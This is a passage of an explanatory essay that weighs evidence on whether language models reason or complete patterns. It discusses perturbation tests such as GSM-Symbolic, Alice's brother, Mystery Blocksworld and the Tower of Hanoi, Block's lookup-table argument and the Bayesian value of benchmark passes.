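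*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) uses a closely related mathematical picture to explain how training on prediction can produce step-by-step reasoning. If the permissible next tokens in a solution depend only on the last few tokens, every solution is a path made of short links, and many solutions share links. A model that has learned the links can join them into solutions it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that an average of at most 20 randomly chosen training solutions per link is enough for the training data to contain every link of 95 per cent of all solutions. There can be vastly more solutions than links. In one test on artificial data, networks learned over 95 per cent of the solutions after training on as few as one in a hundred billion.

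They also trained a small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote each operation, for example "subtract 10 from both sides", and then the resulting equation. It answered 97.3 per cent of new problems correctly. A second version, which wrote only the operations, answered 58.7 per cent correctly, hardly better than the 56.4 per cent of a version that answered directly. In 16.6 per cent of the second version's correct answers, the steps were wrong. The version that wrote out the equations never got a right answer from wrong steps unless the experimenters interfered with its text. Its accuracy stayed fairly high on problems of up to 12 operations, the longest in its training data, and declined on longer ones.

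All the versions learned by predicting tokens, yet one mostly worked through the steps and another mostly guessed. So we can't conclude that a model doesn't reason just because it learned by predicting tokens. The result doesn't show whether a commercial chatbot works through the steps or guesses, and the decline after 12 operations suggests that even the better version had not learned a fully general method.

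Strict invariance would also be a hard test for people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 per cent of people correctly chose colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent did. Some of this difference may reflect a sensible assumption that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Inattention does not fully explain people's errors, because a second group of participants tended to repeat theirs when they saw the same questions again. Models made similar mistakes, although two of the strongest, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent overall, compared with 71 per cent for people.

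Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning about causes. Defenders of a stricter standard can answer that people can also step back and see their mistake, which Studdiford and Lupyan accept. Whether a system meets that standard then depends on what it can do at its best, which sensitivity to content on one occasion doesn't show.

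### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) offers a more specific hypothesis, that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It therefore isn't guaranteed to return any stored text whole, and it often produces combinations that nobody has written before. On this view, the same process accounts for both a model's apparent creativity and its fabrications.

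Subbarao Kambhampati compares tests of reasoning to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it had to think. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has practised with lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on much of the web. To make retrieval harder, his group changed the names of the actions and objects in planning problems. GPT-4's accuracy dropped steeply, while conventional planning programs had no trouble. GPT-4 is long out of date, but if language models rely on retrieval, unfamiliar names should also lower its successors' accuracy, even when the structure of the problem stays the same.

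Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching. He likens the chain of thought to mumbling to jog your memory. The words make it easier to retrieve a good continuation, whether or not they describe how the model gets there. The hypothesis can explain why a model that solves a hard problem may fail at an easier one that is less like its training data. It can also explain why models have improved steadily in mathematics and programming. In those fields, developers can check text automatically and reward it when it combines familiar steps successfully, even if the model hasn't learned the algorithm behind the steps.

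A model that retrieves whole solutions, or templates for them, will fail in the cases predicted in the table above. But a model might instead retrieve single steps that apply to any equation and choose each one based on the current equation. That would be hard to distinguish from following a general procedure.

Kambhampati doubts that a model would describe its steps before solving a problem, because he thinks describing them would be much harder for it than guessing the solution. In the experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, guessing was harder than solving the equation in steps, as long as the model wrote down the current equation at each step. When it didn't, the steps added almost nothing, much as Kambhampati would expect. The experiment used one small model trained on one kind of problem, so it shows that his doubt does not hold for every model but provides little evidence about the largest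 ones.

Kambhampati has also argued that fine-tuning a model on planning problems just converts planning into retrieval. If he said this about every improvement, no result could count against his view. The test with changed names is valuable partly because a model's success on it could be evidence that he is wrong.

### Explanations that only look inferred

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply a similar idea to explanations. Someone who sees wet streets and supposes that it has rained is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, which philosophers call abduction. A more careful person makes an inference to the best explanation by also considering whether a cleaning truck has passed and accepting whichever explanation best fits all the evidence.

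Floridi and colleagues imagine a user asking why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. But the user has described only the cold, which fits both explanations. Floridi and colleagues say the model says this because people often end such advice that way. In a real inference to the best explanation, the reasoner compares the candidates and accepts one on the basis of that comparison. In their view, a model has learned what explanations look like, including the sentence that names the most likely cause, but makes no such comparison.

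This would explain why models often offer an explanation when they should say they don't know, and sometimes invent a medical syndrome to do so. Floridi and colleagues still think models can be useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as a person tests them.

The conversation about the car is invented, however, so it is not evidence of what any model does. A better test would add that the battery is new and that the engine turns over at its normal speed. A system that compares explanations should then stop blaming the battery, while one that repeats the usual advice may not. When models do well on reasoning tests, Floridi and colleagues reply that the models may have seen many similar examples. They may be right, but the claim needs checking case by case, because otherwise they can attribute every success to familiarity and every failure to a lack of reasoning.

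### Two true descriptions of one system

Højer and Floridi and colleagues all argue that because a model produces probable tokens, it is not reasoning. Millière and Buckner named this kind of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. Likewise, the fact that brain activity consists of neurons firing doesn't show that brains cannot think. Such an argument works only with further evidence that this kind of system cannot do the activity in question.

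Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, turn the point into two tests for anyone who wants to explain away a mental capacity. Accepting the alternative explanation must mean rejecting the mental one, and the alternative must be the better explanation.

A model can answer 1,692 because that was the most probable continuation and also have multiplied 36 by 47 to get it. The explanations that compete with multiplication are that the model copied the answer from a web page, interpolated, or used a template. The serious rivals to reasoning are therefore specific, testable claims about how the model arrives at its predictions, such as approximate retrieval.

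Grzankowski and colleagues argue that prediction is too uninformative to be the better explanation, though critics may prefer it because it is simpler. It fits whatever the model writes, so it gives no reason to expect one answer rather than another. By contrast, a model with a general way of counting seats should answer 1,457 when five rows are closed, while one that relies on a template may answer 1,692. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) had already objected in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that next-token prediction alone does not clearly answer straightforward questions about a model's behaviour.

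These replies rebut an argument against reasoning in language models but give no reason to think that the models do reason. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that facts about training can sometimes explain a capacity away. If a model outputs "I am in pain", for example, the many descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain the output without the model being in pain. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, but they list rational deliberation, along with consciousness, among the capacities that may require considerably more.

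### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie are more willing to say that models reason. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this ability can consist entirely in behaviour. People often learn a method by copying others and use it before they understand why it works. Most people who can do long multiplication, for example, would struggle to prove that it always gives the right product. Kempt and Lavie likewise count a model's successful imitation of thinking aloud as reasoning. This is easy to accept for arithmetic, since a program that correctly simulates long multiplication has in fact multiplied the numbers.

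They admit that simulated reasoning is only part of what people do. Badly formed inputs easily disrupt it, and a single wrong step can carry through to the answer. Models also lack common sense and the experience of the world that would ground their words, so they may treat two situations alike because the descriptions look alike. A model that ignored the closed rows in the conference hall would make this kind of mistake.

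An observer using their account could also mistake a system that only replays text for one that reasons. Some solutions in the training data include a mistake, a remark that something looks wrong, and a correction. A system that reproduced one of these from memory would appear to test and revise its own work. Kempt and Lavie could exclude this system because it produces no new information, but to apply that condition, an observer must know that the problem was new to the system. For example, closing five rows of the hall is a good test only if the training data did not already contain that version of the problem.

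## What a behavioural test can show

The value of a test depends on how often reasoners pass it and how often pattern completers do. Closing five rows of the conference hall makes a good test if a system that counts the usable seats will probably answer 1,457 and a system that only completes patterns probably won't. If both would get it right, a right answer doesn't help tell them apart.

### How much a pass is worth

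Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, turns these rates into a change of opinion:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reasoner) / P(pass | pattern completer)

A pass multiplies the odds that a system is a reasoner by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of reasoners divided by that of pattern completers. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. If reasoners pass 90 per cent of the time and pattern completers 80 per cent, a pass moves the odds to 1.125 to 1, which raises the probability that the system reasons from 50 to 53 per cent. On a test that reasoners pass just as often but pattern completers pass only 10 per cent of the time, the same score would move the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability to 90 per cent.

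Reasoners fail the first test 10 per cent of the time and pattern completers 20 per cent, so a failure halves the odds that a model is reasoning and lowers the undecided person's estimate from 50 to 33 per cent. A pass changes the estimate less, which is one reason critics collect easy questions that strong models get wrong.

Nobody knows the pattern completer's pass rate exactly, and several common test defects raise it. One is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close variants of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the training data contained the better test's question with its answer, and that any system trained on the answer repeats it. The pattern completer's pass rate then rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the reasoner's from 0.9 to 0.95, so the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7.

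Guessing also weakens the evidence from a test. A system that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer is only four times as likely from a reasoner that never makes a mistake as from a guesser. If the wording reveals that two of the options are wrong, it is only twice as likely. More questions help because these ratios multiply when the questions are independent, so three correct answers at a ratio of four give a ratio of 64. But the ratios don't multiply if one shortcut works for every question. If the right option is usually the longest, a system that picks the longest will do as well on a hundred questions as on ten.

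An error in the answer key can reverse the result. If the key lists 1,682 instead of 1,692 for the full hall, a system that multiplies correctly fails, and one that has memorised the key passes.

### Turing's judge

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a behavioural test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant success to be sufficient but not necessary for calling a machine intelligent, and he thought of it statistically. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 broadcast in which he said that each jury should judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that it couldn't just answer "machine" every time.

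Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends Turing while allowing that language models may not be intelligent. He argues that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. The judge in Turing's test responds only to the output, much as a cooking competition judge responds to the dish, so how the system passes is irrelevant to the verdict. Like Cappelen and Dever, he points out that people judge one another this way too.

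Rapaport distinguishes a credulous judge, who has a friendly conversation, from an incredulous one, who probes aggressively for features that experts consider part of intelligence. He thinks the general public has accepted language models and that incredulous judges mostly have not. The difference matters because a friendly conversation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that a program that can't reason is about as likely to pass as one that can. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

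Turing also mentioned the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner can ask whatever the pupil is least likely to have prepared, so anyone who has only memorised answers is less likely to pass. Rapaport explains how people come to a verdict, but a user who lets an agent book flights also needs to know whether it will cope with errands nobody has tried yet, and how it produced its earlier answers is relevant to that.

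### A machine with every answer

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no examiner, however clever, could tell from behaviour alone whether a system is intelligent. By "intelligence" he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason. He made the behavioural criterion as strong as he could, requiring a system to have the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

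Block then described a machine that meets the criterion. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Changing the number of rows in the hall would expose ordinary recall but not this machine, because its list covers every version of the question.

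According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He allows that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent, so long as those mechanisms were not like the machine's.

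Block argued that his machine refutes the criterion even if nobody could build it, because the criterion was supposed to tell us what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that sort. He estimated that the machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Stuart Shieber accepts this reply but thinks it barely weakens the test. He argues that passing can be statistical, though not logical, proof of intelligence, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated how long a conversation such a table could cover. At about 17 bits of information per second of speech, each extra second makes the table roughly a hundred thousand times larger. A store the size of the universe,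 with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit of volume), could hold a table for 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times older would add about half a second. When Shieber allowed for the time signals take to cross the store, the limit fell to 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density, it was under six seconds.

Block's machine passes every test, so no pass can count against it. We can rule it out because physics makes it absurdly improbable before the conversation begins. Block is entitled to conclude that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He can add that excluding the lookup table because of its size puts a condition on the machine's internals, which is the kind of condition he was arguing for. Shieber is entitled to conclude that anything that passes a long test in the real world is doing something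 other than looking up complete conversations.

That something may not be reasoning. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports the view that a compact program could pass only if it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds the view interesting but does not take a side. Block suggested a smaller alternative to his original machine, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's and might do as well as most people. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Block's original machine, since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The hybrid is more like the heuristics and templates that critics suspect language models of using, and Shieber's calculation does not rule it out.

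Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether even the full table must be unintelligent. He supposes that scientists have a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert it into a table, as programmers sometimes replace a calculation with stored results to make it faster. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no obvious reason to deny that the converted one is too. So the argument that the table is unintelligent depends partly on where the table came from.

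### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well that ability shows on a given occasion. A test-taker can perform well without the competence by using a shortcut, or perform badly despite having it because of an irrelevant obstacle.

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) describes a case where it is hard to say which failures count. He showed several models a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three gaps, and asked for the fewest moves to a target arrangement. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 gave a "carefully reasoned" minimum of 30 moves, but the puzzle takes 15. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of pieces altogether. But when Sotala first asked Claude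 how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. After he gave it the actual puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

So Claude could solve the puzzle with a program once it was given a hint. Part of the difficulty was probably the format. A reader who tried the puzzle using only typed text, with no drawing or copying, also kept losing track of the pieces before solving it. Forgetting to use a known method is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because choosing a method is arguably part of reasoning. Unless critics and defenders first say which ability the puzzle is meant to measure, they can agree about what Claude did and still disagree about whether it counts as a failure of reasoning.

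A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that such a model may not be attempting the task it is given. Textbooks contain deliberate mistakes for students to learn from, so a base model that answers "C" to a multiple-choice question might have gone on to explain why C is wrong. A marking program that reads only the letter would record an error in reasoning, even if the model was not trying to give the right answer.

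The same uncertainty affects right answers. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. A model can also produce this answer without logic, by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. The researchers then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner". The same shortcut now gives "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. They tried 7,600 prompts of each kind, and most of the models gave the shortcut's answer to most prompts of both kinds.

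Chan and colleagues did not trace the computation inside these models, so the behaviour is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove that the models used it. The experiment shows that a test of modus ponens needs invalid arguments as well as valid ones, because the models' logic would have looked sound on the valid prompts alone. Chan and colleagues recommend testing models further trained to follow instructions. That training is meant to produce correct answers, so a wrong answer is better evidence of inability. Their stronger claim, that any logic in a base model is incidental, is less secure, for the same reason as Højer's argument from the training objective.

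### When people fail too

People tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable. This is one example of what psychologists call a content effect, in which the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it. A typical argument is "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the same reasoning would show that cats, which also need water, are flowers.

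The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly choose beer and 16.

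In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models, like people, did better on syllogisms and the Wason selection task when the content supported the logically correct answer. According to Chan and colleagues, the study included base models, which are not trained to answer questions, so some of the errors may not have been attempts at a correct answer.

When a model makes a mistake, defenders often point out that people make it too. This is a good answer to the claim that a reasoner would never fail in that way. If most people fail the abstract card task, and people can reason, a model's failure there hardly lowers the odds that it reasons. But making the same mistake as people doesn't raise the odds either. Language models learn from human text, mistakes included, so a pattern completer could also be expected to make human-looking mistakes.

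How a model responds after a mistake can be more informative than the mistake itself. One of Sotala's readers doubted that an average person could show that a solution to the sliding puzzle was the shortest. Sotala agreed, but said that a person would still notice an illegal move once someone pointed to it. Several of the models he tested admitted that a diagonal move was illegal, but Claude, when asked about a faulty move, reworded its description and kept the move. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Comparing a person with a model is fair only if both get the same hints, time and tools.

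### Once a test is public

Sotala expected his examples to lose their value quickly. He wrote that if later models solved all of them, this would be "zero evidence" that they could reach artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI that can recognise and adapt to new kinds of problem. The failures had surprised him because the tasks were easy compared with other things the models could do, and he took this as a sign that their training did not generalise. Developers could easily train a model on each task he described, and its success would then show only that they had done so.

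This is right for a task that developers have trained on, because both kinds of system will now pass and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But some later successes provide more than zero evidence. Another reader reported that o4-mini, released that day, had solved the sliding puzzle on its first attempt. OpenAI could not have trained it on a post that had just appeared. The evidence is modest, because the model may have written a search program and its training may have included similar puzzles.

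Sotala's argument could make the negative view impossible to test. He told one critic that he expected models to keep showing "puzzling deficiencies" in important tasks they had not been specifically trained for. Someone will probably always find such a deficiency, in people as well as in models. The critic replied that predictions about the limits of language models have often been wrong, and called for randomised tests, which developers cannot train for item by item.

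But Sotala also made claims that could prove wrong. He said he would change his mind if larger models began to generalise better at the old rate. He first gave a 70 per cent chance that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, then lowered it to at most 30 per cent after working out in the discussion how such models might learn to check their own work. He also predicted that models would keep "failing to produce much in the way of novel results". The solution of the unit distance problem a year later, among other results, counted against that prediction. A view that makes such predictions is testable, as long as the people who hold it treat failed predictions as evidence against it.

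Commitments of this kind need precise wording. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, the author decided the prediction had clearly failed, but then checked and found the case more ambiguous.

A fairer test would be one that neither side can prepare for. An independent group could write a program that invents small sets of rules, say for booking rooms in an imaginary office, with new words and new rules each time. The group would keep the program secret until developers had finished training the models. The two sides would agree on the tools, the time and the number of attempts. The group would also give the same problems to people and to a simple template-matching system, whose pass rate would provide an estimate of the pattern completer's.

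Each side would then write down how likely it thinks a given score is. If a defender gives an 80 per cent chance that the model will solve nine problems in ten, and a sceptic gives 20 per cent, success should move an undecided observer's odds fourfold towards the defender, and failure fourfold towards the sceptic. Both sides would also have to raise any objections to the test in advance, so that the sceptic could not dismiss a success afterwards because the problems were too familiar, or the defender a failure because the format was unfair. After publication the program would be of little further use, for Sotala's reason, and the next round would need a new one.

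A sceptic who agrees with Block may be unable to name any score that would be enough. That position is consistent, but to be fair, the sceptic would have to say, before anyone looks, what internal processing would count as reasoning.

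## Tests that change a familiar problem or make it longer

A perturbation test changes a problem in a way that should leave the method of solving it the same, or alter it in a known way, and checks how the answers change. Closing five rows of the conference hall is one example. Researchers have also swapped names and numbers, added irrelevant facts, disguised the vocabulary and made puzzles longer. Many of the best-known results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. They are out of date as measurements of what language models can do, but they still show which changes can distinguish a general procedure from something less general.

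### New numbers and smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals. The numbers stayed close to the original range, so the arithmetic was barely more difficult.

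They also made some questions longer by adding clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the bill to $24. A second clause takes 25 per cent off any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

The most damaging change was a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. Here is one such pair, slightly reworded:

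- Original: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?
- Altered: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are slightly smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The answer to both is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Given the altered version, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

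Four of the 25 models in the study scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate steps from their training data. The results in the column for new names and numbers give this conclusion little support, since the stronger models' scores barely fell. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues also objected to the statistical test behind the claim of a general drop, because it treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact when a score on so few questions is uncertain by several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues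 defend their own assumptions but accept that the drop is not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

The test with the irrelevant clause gives better evidence, because the losses in accuracy are far too large to be noise. The errors also seem to come from applying templates. The models tended to subtract when a problem mentioned smaller fruit and multiply when it mentioned a discount, whatever the context. Eight worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant clause helped some models a good deal, but others still did poorly.

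Some of the altered questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that is left, which gives the models' answer of $39. Pupils also learn that the numbers in a school problem are usually there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues rely on what one would expect of a pupil who understands the mathematics, not on measured scores. But ambiguity can't explain every error. When another question gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview used last year's prices.

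The newest model in the study dates from September 2024, so the table doesn't show how models in 2026 would score. Reasoning models were already less sensitive to added length than the others, but a single distracting clause still lowered the best reasoning model's score by 15 points.

### Alice's brother

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave dozens of models this problem with four different pairs of small numbers. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one.

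GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The researchers ran each version 60 times, so the difference was not luck. Random slips wouldn't explain it either, because a system that usually applied the right rule but sometimes forgot to count Alice should do about equally well on all four versions. Something about the particular numbers affected the answer.

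To find out whether the models lacked some simpler skill, Nezhurina and colleagues asked other questions about the same family: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original question did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could parse the sentence, add the numbers and work out that Alice is a girl, but they could not reliably combine these abilities.

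Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the problem was published online, and solved it nearly every time. But it did badly on a version that appeared after its release, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother and the solver is told how many sisters Alice has and how many brothers Bob has. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem to check whether exposure in training could explain this. Its score on the original rose from near zero to near perfect, but its score on the Alice and Bob version stayed poor. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's training data contained the problem, but it shows that such data would be enough to produce the pattern.

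Reasoning models did better but still had the same weakness. On a version of the problem about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent and o1-mini 53 per cent, and their scores varied widely with the numbers used in the problem. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 94 per cent on a benchmark of competition mathematics but 0.3 per cent on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 per cent across this version and two harder ones, and their scores varied only a little.

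The paper appeared in January 2026, but the newest closed model it tests is o3-mini, released a year earlier. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. Nearly all of them depend on noticing that the person in the question belongs to one of the groups, which people might miss too. The uneven scores are harder to dismiss than the low ones, because people who miss this should miss it whatever numbers the problem uses.

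### Altering problems automatically

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote their templates by hand. In *A Ladder of Reasoning*, Lawrence describes RE-IMAGINE, a Microsoft Research system that alters problems automatically. A language model translates a problem into a short program that solves it. Software then changes the program, for example by altering a number or adding a condition, and a language model translates the changed program back into ordinary language. Running the changed program gives the correct answer to the new problem.

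The system produces problems at three levels. Level 1 is the original benchmark. Level 2 changes values or adds useless information, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. Level 3 gives the model the original problem and then changes one of its facts. For Oliver's kiwis, a Level 3 question could change the number picked on Sunday to three times Friday's, which makes the new total 44 + 58 + 132 = 234.

Accuracy fell from each level to the next on four benchmarks covering mathematics, code and questions about causes. Models did worse on two-step Level 3 problems than on six-step Level 1 problems. Longer problems should be harder for anyone working them out, so this suggests that much of the models' accuracy at Level 1 came from familiarity with the problems.

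Lawrence considers the altered problems no harder for a reasoner with the right strategy. This is debatable at Level 3, where the reader has to keep track of two versions of the story and decide which of the old facts still apply. People also find it harder to reason about a situation they have just been told to revise. The translation can go wrong too, so the researchers check it by translating back, running the code and reviewing samples by hand. A drop in performance from Level 1 to Level 2 is therefore easier to interpret than a drop to Level 3.

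### Blocksworld in disguise

Kambhampati's test with changed names uses Blocksworld, a standard problem in AI planning. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, a hand can move one at a time, and the planner has to find a sequence of moves that produces a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and relations. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block being on top of another becomes "craves".

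People object that the disguise replaces familiar words with ones that may mislead. "Attack" and "crave" have meanings unrelated to the rules, so a model might fail because the text is confusing. Kambhampati's group also has a version with meaningless strings of letters, which avoids misleading associations but is tedious to read and copy.

When the group tested o1-preview in September 2024, it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of the Mystery ones and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. Earlier language models had solved almost none of the disguised problems. The misleading words can't have been the whole difficulty, since o1-preview did worse when random strings replaced them. But it must also have been doing more than retrieving plans by their vocabulary, because it solved more than a third of the problems with random strings.

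In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse when the names in the problems were disguised, but their performance dropped less than that of earlier models. The smaller drop counts against the hypothesis that models retrieve plans by familiar wording. One could revise the hypothesis to say that the models now retrieve more abstract patterns, but it would then be harder to distinguish from the claim that they have learned to plan.

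o1-preview had a further weakness. On larger Blocksworld problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only about 24 per cent, even with ordinary names. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* credits Kambhampati with perhaps being the first to find in a reasoning model the kind of failure that Apple made famous the following year.

### The Tower of Hanoi

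The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest of n disks can move, the other n − 1 must be out of the way, all on the middle peg. Getting them there is a smaller Tower of Hanoi. The largest disk then moves once, and the other n − 1 have to move again to land on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

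T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1,

and so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. The method never changes, which makes the puzzle convenient for finding out whether a system that can solve a small case has a procedure for the large ones.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and used a simulator to check every move. The models could solve small towers, but accuracy fell steeply from about seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond a point that varied by model. The paper became notorious for two other results. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less before answering, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt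 included the algorithm and they only had to carry it out.

Shojaee and colleagues compared some of the reasoning models with versions that did not write a long chain of thought. The versions without it did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither solved any of the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

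### Output limits and a boat that was too small

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting most of the writing to the model Claude Opus. The reply objects that the test confused being unable to solve a puzzle with being unable or unwilling to write out the solution. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for 12 disks needs roughly 41,000 tokens. A solution for 13 needs roughly 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit in Apple's tests. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

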